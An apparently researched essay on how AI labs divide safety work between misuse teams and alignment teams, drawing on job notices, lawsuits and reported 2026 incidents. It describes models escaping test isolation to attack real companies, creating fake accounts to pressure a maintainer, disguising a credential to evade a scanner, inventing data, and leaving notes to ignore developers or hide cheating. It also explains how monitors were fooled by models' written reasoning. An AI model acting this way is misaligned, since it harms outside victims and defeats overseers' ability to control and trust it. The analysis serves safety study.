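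Weapons fit this explanation less well. Anthropic built classifiers against biological and chemical weapons before anyone was known to have used a model in such an attack. Platforms had banned some dangerous instructions, but they had no comparable programme for deciding how much biology a product should explain.

OpenAI's investigators were slow to look for users in distress. Social media platforms had long experience with self-harm, so a lack of precedent cannot be the reason. The investigators may have inherited only the platforms' habit of looking for adversaries, which would explain the delay, since a suicidal teenager is not an adversary.

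Teams can also take up a risk familiar from platforms without waiting for an incident. Before releasing a tool that let Claude operate a computer, Anthropic worked out that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, one of the oldest problems on the internet. The company built new detection methods before the launch, along with a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Anthropic's policy staff also consider the likelihood and scale of possible misuse under five headings: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. These headings are broad enough to include harms that no platform has had to deal with. In its job notice for a *Product Manager, Safeguards*, Anthropic asks for someone who can "think beyond past checklists and playbooks", though the notice is evidence only of what the company wants.

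### Law and liability

Legal pressure should produce similar work at every lab under the same laws, regardless of who works there. Most of that work should concern harms for which a regulator or a plaintiff could take legal action against the company.

Child safety fits this explanation too, so it does not show whether law or inheritance matters more. Anthropic's child safety analyst coordinates the reports to NCMEC that US law requires. But companies have to report abuse material only once they learn of it, so the law alone does not explain why OpenAI scans every image that people upload. The law does not guarantee prevention either. xAI was subject to the same federal reporting law as OpenAI and Anthropic, yet CNN reported in February 2026 that its chatbot Grok had produced nonconsensual pornographic images of women and children for weeks before the company stepped in.

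The suicide cases are the best evidence for the effect of liability. OpenAI launched parental controls the month after the Raine family sued, then expanded its work on mental health. But it had already banned help with self-harm and trained a classifier to detect it before the lawsuit. Liability seems to explain the extent and timing of OpenAI's work on self-harm better than why that work began.

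Influence operations are harder to explain this way. Much of the propaganda that OpenAI investigates would be legal if a real person published it under their own name, and nobody was likely to sue the company over a flattering article about Angola's president. Fear of bad publicity is a more plausible commercial motive, especially around elections, but a lab without any former platform staff would have that motive too.

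Alignment teams had even less legal reason to begin their work, since their researchers were studying how to supervise future models long before a court or regulator had a case about a model that deceived its developer. The law may still change what these teams do now.

### Harms that leave evidence

Misuse usually involves a user whose activity is logged, and sometimes a victim who complains. If this explains how labs divide the work, safeguards teams would take up the harms that appear in ordinary traffic, and alignment teams would take up those that researchers have to provoke in experiments. The boundary would also move as model failures become easier to see.

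OpenAI's early experience with GPT-3 supports this explanation, because its staff changed their priorities after seeing what customers were doing with the model.

A lab can overlook evidence it already has, though. If the Raine family's allegations are right, OpenAI had a record of the danger to Adam and did not use it. A lab has to decide which records its staff will read and how they should respond.

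Misalignment can leave extensive records too. OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* is for a team that monitors models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. The company uses this monitoring to detect misbehaviour during its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. It can therefore see some misalignment before release, but no customers are involved at this stage, so there is no injured outsider to make it respond. A company's response may depend more on whether someone can complain than on whether the failure is visible.

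Weapons protections again fit the pattern only in part. A safeguards team can practically do this work because a request for help with a pathogen appears in a conversation, where a classifier can look for it. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic started the work before an attack, when there were no victims to prompt it.

The boundary seems to be moving as this explanation predicts. In OpenAI's job listing for *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*, the investigator sits on the same team as those who look for fraudsters, but examines models. The investigator looks for signs such as a model persisting with a task, finding ways around obstacles or expanding its own capabilities, and has to distinguish them from normal work. OpenAI's listing for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* says the researcher will "mine incidents" and turn real failures into material for training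 and tests.

These notices also reflect the influence of trust and safety. OpenAI lists it as a suitable background for the investigator, alongside AI safety and security. When agents began to leave evidence of their own failures, the company could investigate them with methods it already had for people.

### Research groups with their own questions

Alignment teams may study deception and the supervision of powerful models because those were the questions their founders wanted to answer. If so, their agenda should stay much the same even when researchers move to a company with different products and customers.

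Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 is a good test. Leike, the former co-leader of Superalignment, had resigned earlier that month and then explained that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), he said he would "continue the superalignment mission" at Anthropic, and he listed three subjects for his new team:

- Scalable oversight, or helping people supervise models whose work they cannot easily check
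- Weak-to-strong generalisation, or whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model to behave as intended
- Automated alignment research, or using AI to speed up work on alignment

Anthropic's job notice *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* later included research topics that don't depend on customer complaints, among them scalable oversight, automated alignment research and "model organisms" of misalignment. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study how such failures arise.

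Leike presumably brought the agenda with him to Anthropic, much as Ben Nimmo brought knowledge of influence operations to OpenAI. Its appearance at both companies therefore does not show that they reached it independently. Staff members' earlier work may shape which risks both kinds of team take up, since many misuse staff came from platforms and alignment staff came from research groups.

Anthropic's account of its research history is weak evidence of why any one team chose its subjects, because it is standard text about the whole company. The paragraph tracing Anthropic's research to earlier work such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Learning from Human Preferences* appears in both the Alignment Science job notice and the notice for a child safety analyst.

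Research origins best explain the weapons protections. In an early account of its tests for severe risks, Anthropic described experts spending more than 100 hours with a model to discover what it could do in their field. The company wanted to turn their knowledge into automated tests that it could repeat on later models. Because this research concerned a possible harm, it could begin without an incident. By 2025 guarding against that harm was part of a misuse team's daily work, and Safeguards was running classifiers and probes on every turn of a conversation with Claude Opus, as the team's leader explained in *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*.

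### Sharma, Vallone and other crossings

Not everyone in a safeguards team came from a social media platform. Mrinank Sharma took a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford, where he modelled how public health measures affected the spread of Covid-19, and joined Anthropic in August 2023. He led the Safeguards Research Team from its launch in 2025 until he left in February 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* mentions research on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users.

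Bioterrorism is a misuse problem because it requires someone who wants to cause harm. Sycophancy is closer to misalignment. A model can tell a user that a bad business plan is brilliant without anyone breaking a rule, and banning the user would not make the model more honest. So Sharma worked on both kinds of risk. Anthropic announced the Safeguards Research Team on its alignment blog and expected the team to help the wider Safeguards organisation spot early signs of misalignment.

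Sharma's background is weak evidence about the staff who enforce rules, however. Anthropic told CNN that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. In his resignation letter, he warned that "the world is in peril", but he referred to the company only vaguely and did not explain why he was leaving. The letter is therefore poor evidence about how Anthropic divides its safety work.

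Andrea Vallone moved in the other direction. During three years at OpenAI, she founded the Model Policy research team and worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models. In her last year there, she led research on how a model should respond to signs of emotional dependence or mental distress. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

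By then, families had sued over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, and the US Senate had held hearings. Vallone's subject shows that alignment teams also take up immediate risks. The danger in these conversations comes largely from the model's reply, and the person at risk is the user. It therefore makes sense to treat a reply that deepens someone's dependence as a fault in the model's behaviour, even though lawyers and journalists made the subject urgent.

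Her move may reflect the breadth of Anthropic's alignment work as much as a change in her own work. Anthropic makes the team responsible for its assistant's "ideal persona" as well as for evaluation and oversight. In one of its recent studies, 50 professional analysts used a coding agent that was randomly assigned to favour one of two defensible decisions. Most analysts followed the agent's preference, and few mentioned it afterwards as a reason. This effect could already exist among ordinary users, without a rogue model or a criminal being involved.

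Anthropic has blurred the boundary in its other hiring as well. It has sought people from trust and safety, content operations or policy enforcement to design and run evaluations of its models. For another post, it wanted a Safeguards engineer to detect both forbidden uses and "unwanted model behaviors". *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, another of its job advertisements, describes a new team that looks for malicious accounts and for ways to train models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. The team has about three researchers for every software engineer, and trust and safety is one of several useful backgrounds for the job.

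Alignment researchers also work on misuse. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that confines dual-use knowledge, which can help with both legitimate and harmful work, to particular parts of a model. A developer can switch those parts off for some users. Another study from July 2026 is more typical of the field. It covers cases of models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor AI. Of these subjects, fraud would be familiar to an investigator from a payments company.

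### Have AI labs ignored what platforms learned?

Antonina Vykhrest believes that AI safety researchers and trust and safety workers talk past each other, and that AI companies are repeating old mistakes. Vykhrest draws five lessons from platforms: use social as well as technical expertise, design for safety from the start, disclose problems, prepare for unintended harms, and include affected people in finding solutions.

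She wants specialists to help design products as well as attack finished models. Child development experts would help design products for children, and mental health professionals would work on AI companions. She also wants affected people to take part, and companies to pay them for their knowledge. She warns that a company that hides its failures will probably lose more trust when someone leaks them than if it had disclosed them.

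The suicide cases make this criticism hard to dismiss. Long before any lawsuit, specialists in adolescent mental health might have asked what would happen after OpenAI's classifier flagged a child.

Vykhrest's advice applies less directly to a model that hides its intentions, because the teenagers and parents who can explain what makes a chatbot's answer harmful cannot tell whether a model behaves well only during tests. She accepts that alignment, interpretability and autonomous systems present new technical problems. She also credits Anthropic and OpenAI with bringing specialists into their safety teams and praises some of Anthropic's disclosures. Her criticism is strongest when a lab keeps those specialists away from the people who design its products.

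Not all platform veterans want labs to copy what platforms did. In *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), Iyer recalls counting reports of bullying and views of hate speech at Meta. The company could reduce these numbers because it had defined what counted, but users still encountered things that hurt them and broke no rule. For example, "nice sweater" can be a compliment or part of a bullying campaign, and a moderator would need to know the history between the two people to tell which.

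Iyer recommends surveys that ask people what happened to them, even though their answers are imperfect. An AI lab following this advice would ask users whether a chatbot had made them feel worse or more dependent, instead of relying on violations and bans. Iyer also prefers designs that prevent trouble, such as limits on how many strangers a new user can contact. Labs that inherited the platforms' enforcement methods took on methods that experienced platform staff had already found insufficient.

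David Sullivan, who heads a trust and safety industry association, sees one benefit in the layoffs at platforms. Some of the people laid off went to work on AI, where they could help companies avoid familiar mistakes. He also points out that trust and safety teams are major users of AI, and thinks they should have a larger role in making it safe.

*AI safety on whose terms?*, the Social Science Research Council's extract from a 2023 *Science* editorial by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, contrasts large companies' reported investment in AI safety with cuts to the trust and safety teams that dealt with current harms. They considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a "sociotechnical approach", which studies technology together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of AI.

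OpenAI's staffing that year gave some support to Lazar and Nelson's description, since the company left its trust and safety post unfilled while its Superalignment team was getting under way. But OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in 2024 and went on hiring abuse investigators, while Anthropic expanded its misuse team, so alignment research at these two labs did not simply grow at the expense of misuse work. The description better fits companies such as X, which made deep cuts.

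The difference in advertised pay between technical and operational jobs is larger than any consistent difference between misuse and alignment. Anthropic has offered $350,000 to $850,000 for research engineers in Safeguards Labs and $315,000 to $340,000 for researchers in Alignment Science, but $245,000 to $285,000 for the child safety analyst. These notices may come from different years, and much of the gap probably reflects competition for machine learning researchers. Still, the gap partly supports Lazar and Nelson's complaint even inside safeguards teams, since technical staff may have more influence over what counts as a solution.

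### Does work on misuse distract from misalignment?

Some people concerned about misalignment think Anthropic should put fewer of its best researchers on misuse. In 2025, the leader of Safeguards advertised for machine learning experts in *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. A reader replied that most of these experts could do something more valuable, because the reader considered misalignment the greater danger and misuse through a lab's own servers the easier problem to solve.

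The reader also doubted how much any one company's safeguards could achieve. A criminal could use a rival's model, steal a model's weights or download an open model. The reader estimated that open models were six to twelve months behind the frontier. Alignment research at Anthropic might help several companies, but blocking a dangerous request to Claude would only prevent misuse of Claude.

The Safeguards leader, who had recently arrived from Google DeepMind, agreed that alignment was extremely important but disputed the last point. Anthropic's safety measures had influenced the leader's work at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic planned to keep publishing its methods. This is first-hand evidence that practices can spread between labs, but sharing them does not solve the problem of open models, whose users can remove or avoid a company's controls.

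Another participant defended safeguards work mainly for its usefulness against misalignment, since both the technical methods and the politics of getting a company to adopt them might be similar. But this participant still thought people who mainly wanted to reduce misalignment should choose the alignment team by default.

Monitoring is the most promising example of such a carry-over. A probe can check a model's internal state for signs of weapons work, and a similar probe could in principle check for deception. But a model may avoid detection in ways that a human user does not. Anthropic's alignment researchers have built a test, SLEIGHT-Bench, from records of evasive behaviour that exploits blind spots in AI monitors. A monitor that performs well against jailbreaks might still fail this test.

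The argument about wasted effort applies best to people who could do either job. A machine learning researcher might choose between working on classifiers and working on scalable oversight, so an extra hire in Safeguards can mean one fewer in alignment. A specialist in reporting child abuse doesn't have that choice. Moving that person's salary to alignment might pay for another researcher, but the company would still have to handle the reports.

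Classifiers that monitor customers also offer little protection against an executive, a government or a thief with enough access to turn them off. Preventing such people from using AI to gain power requires computer security and checks on the lab's own staff. A safeguards team can stop many ordinary criminals without solving this problem, so its success against them doesn't show that misuse as a whole is under control.

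The AI researcher Richard Ngo questions whether the distinction between misuse and misalignment is a useful way to organise work. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he observes that people still mostly use AI as a tool, but that once AI systems act as agents, someone who wants to misuse one will tell it to do something by itself. From then on, its actions may look almost identical to those of a misaligned agent that started without such an order.

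Ngo is probably right about detection, because a monitor can spot an agent copying stolen files regardless of who wanted them. But the remedy still depends on why the agent did it. A lab can quickly close a thief's account, but if the agent acted against an honest user's wishes, researchers have to find out what in its training or instructions led it to do so.

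## When the model itself causes the incident

Until 2026, alignment researchers mostly studied failures they had provoked themselves. That July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had got past the controls meant to isolate them and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude had broken into real companies' systems too. Both labs had to notify victims and inform the public, as they would after serious misuse, although no customer was responsible.

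### Claude's break-ins during security tests

On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In each incident, Claude was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the tests, which were built by an outside firm called Irregular, gave it access. As is normal in such tests, Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that stop customers from hacking with Claude. The incidents spanned six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed.

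In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation, Anthropic's staff found runs that their first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. They widened the search to 481 million records. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude then read those more closely. Safeguards teams filter customers' conversations in much the same way. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

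Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Throughout, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

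In July Anthropic largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and admitted it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had restarted the original runs from chosen points and changed the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model carried on in most of the replays, so it had apparently stopped in the original run partly by luck.

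Anthropic concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence however justified continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuing a task. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the exercise.

Alignment researchers can replay an incident with one fact changed, which fraud investigators cannot do. This gives researchers an unusually direct way to test an explanation, but a replay is itself a simulation. In a rebuilt version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Neither figure is therefore a good forecast of what the models would do on the real internet.

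### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that July. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. On July 28, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* gives a final count of 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious instance, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Platform investigators look for fake accounts like these every day, though they expect a person to be running them. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

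AISI's test was partly at fault because it mistakenly included tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. AISI had also not told the models to avoid social engineering, which means tricking or pressuring people to gain access. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Researchers replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When they questioned the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Two organisations had now found, using different tests, that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm and continue anyway. Newer Claude models attacked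 less often in AISI's replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

### Compared with an espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks that people directed against real organisations. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude against about thirty targets. The operators had told Claude that it was doing authorised security work. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, part of its Safeguards organisation, investigated.

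| Step | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Break-ins during tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Monitoring of customers' activity | A search of old test records |
| Timeline | Accounts and their conversations | The model's actions and written reasoning |
| Cause | Operators who lied about their purpose | An open connection, biased reasoning and recklessness |
| First response | Bans on the operators' accounts | Tighter isolation and monitoring of tests |
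| Victims | Anthropic notified them | Anthropic notified them |
| Lasting repair | Better detection of similar attacks | New training, tests, monitors and rules for test partners |
| Disclosure | A public report | Public reports, one full transcript and an outside inquiry |

Most of the steps for handling misuse also apply when the model causes the incident, but the outside inquiry goes further than is usual in misuse cases. Anthropic agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, at least eight weeks, access to a wide range of transcripts, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike, and METR and the research group Redwood Research wrote their own reports.

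Banning an account does not fix the problem when the model itself causes the incident. Nobody at Irregular or AISI wanted the models to attack outsiders, and closing their accounts would not have changed Mythos 5. The nearest equivalent to a ban would be to withdraw the model or abandon its training, a far greater loss to a lab than one customer.

Security specialists and alignment researchers disagree about whether the main fix should be to containment or to the model. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, calls the Hugging Face case more of a "containment story" than an attacker story and argues that long-established security practices would still decide the outcome. Anthropic accepts that none of its four incidents would have happened if Irregular's tests had been properly cut off from the internet. But containment cannot explain why some models attacked far more often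 than others in the same rebuilt exercise, and it offers less protection when a customer needs an agent that can use the internet. McKerchar is right about the quickest fix, but a lab that only improved containment would still release a model with the same faults.

Repairing the training is harder because Anthropic could not find a single root cause. It did find that in about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake, which was true in those episodes. Anthropic raises the possibility that a model that learns mostly in simulations comes to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. The company had more success with exercises that a model cannot legitimately complete and that reward it only for giving up. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

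Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

These similarities are weak evidence that alignment teams learned incident response from trust and safety. Computer security teams were reconstructing timelines, notifying victims and publishing post-mortems before either kind of lab team existed. Security specialists also took part in several of these investigations, and the break-ins were computer security incidents, whatever their cause.

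### OpenAI's pause and its new reviews

By September OpenAI had set deadlines for reporting misalignment. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff decide how much investigation it needs. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards.

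The first six cases had not met such deadlines, since the earliest dated from the previous October. In one, a model that could not retrieve the earnings data it needed invented some. In another, a model wrote summaries that it would later read, and included instructions to ignore developers' messages. Platforms report enforcement actions by the million, but a single case of model misbehavior can be worth publishing because it may reveal a tendency that every copy of the model shares.

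On September 20 an agent working on a search task during training found a gap in the network's restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm.

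OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 but kept ChatGPT running. It announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents did not appear to have revealed any non-public information, but OpenAI warned the agencies involved. OpenAI also said it expected to have to pause again.

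During the pause, OpenAI investigated the cause and closed the gap at two independent layers. Although the affected training run had already penalised this kind of escape, OpenAI decided to begin a new run with more alignment work rather than restart the old one. It has since built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

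In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for a new model. In the research stage, the model trains without an internet connection, and OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. In the second stage, employees can use the model in their ordinary work, where it may have access to the internet, internal messages and source code. In the third, OpenAI releases it to customers. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence is insufficient.

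An internal advisory group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee's independence matters more now that the company's safety teams are part of its research division.

After release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for accounts involved in hacking, biological misuse or copying its models, and for misalignment in the models themselves. Evidence from several accounts can help with all of these searches. At this stage, at least, OpenAI has added misalignment to an investigation method it already used for misuse.

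### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Anthropic tested which of its existing tools would have caught the first three break-ins. The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have blocked all three. They flag attacks regardless of who wanted them, so Anthropic cannot use them in tests where a model's task is to attack something.

A monitor designed mainly to catch sabotage did worst on the most serious case, where it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written claims that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A fraud investigator would know not to rely on a suspect's own account, but much of the monitoring of AI agents depends on reading the agents' own written reasoning.

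Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this written reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives, Fortune (2026) notes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their written reasoning. Labs can also check a model's internal activity, as Anthropic does when it uses probes to look for signs of weapons work. OpenAI's new monitoring begins with detectors that check this activity for every word or word fragment the model produces. They pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

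However, internal activity can be hard to interpret. When Anthropic's researchers examined it for the September assessment, they found only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it. Policy experts can check a misuse classifier by labeling a sample of conversations and comparing their labels with its flags, but nobody can label a model's hidden motives with the same confidence.

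### Failures that nobody sees

An incident-driven approach to misalignment is limited because a model might do harm without leaving an incident to investigate. Even crude failures can go unnoticed. Anthropic's fourth break-in went undetected from January until August, and according to 北京商报, two of the affected companies did not know anyone had been in their systems until Anthropic told them. A model that deliberately avoided detection could leave even less evidence. OpenAI has already caught models leaving notes for their future selves about how to cover up cheating, and its disclosures would not include any models that did this more skilfully.

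Some failures might also be impossible to correct afterwards. If a model copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, retraining the original would not change the copy. Labs have accepted similar reasoning about misuse, since they built protections against biological weapons without waiting for an attack.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) makes the best case for learning from small failures. Employees were trying out a model that could work by itself for very long periods when it began getting around restrictions. In one case it disguised a login credential so a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When staff replayed earlier situations,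 the new safeguards caught considerably more bad behaviour and missed only minor cases. Improvement on the new tests also led to safer behaviour in real use.

OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The lessons were sound, but OpenAI had not yet applied them everywhere. Its monitoring had focused on models that employees were using and on major training runs, and had not covered every evaluation in which a model could use tools.

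Anthropic also had warnings. It had previously seen one model rationalise price-fixing in a business exercise and another search recklessly for users' credentials. It considers the break-ins more severe forms of the same faults, but its pre-release tests of Mythos 5 did not reveal how far the model would go.

Mowshowitz accepts that gradual deployment can work if a lab uses it to find the underlying problem. He thinks a lab that only patches each new failure is "sitting on a time bomb". The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which of these the labs are doing. Biased reasoning fell in Anthropic's newer models before the company had begun tracking it closely, which suggests that broader changes in training helped, but Anthropic still cannot explain why it was so severe in Mythos 5. The reply that small failures give warning is also much less reassuring for a model that behaves well whenever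 it suspects a test than for one that fails openly.

A lab can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any incident happens. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that labs have safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, with full safety cases as the long-term aim. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a case that covered nine ways misalignment could cause harm. For each, the team wrote a couple of pages on why its evidence about the model and its monitors meant that the risk was low. Writing a safety case forces a lab to consider failures that have not happened yet, but only those its staff can imagine. Much of the evidence also still comes from tests and monitors that a model might evade.
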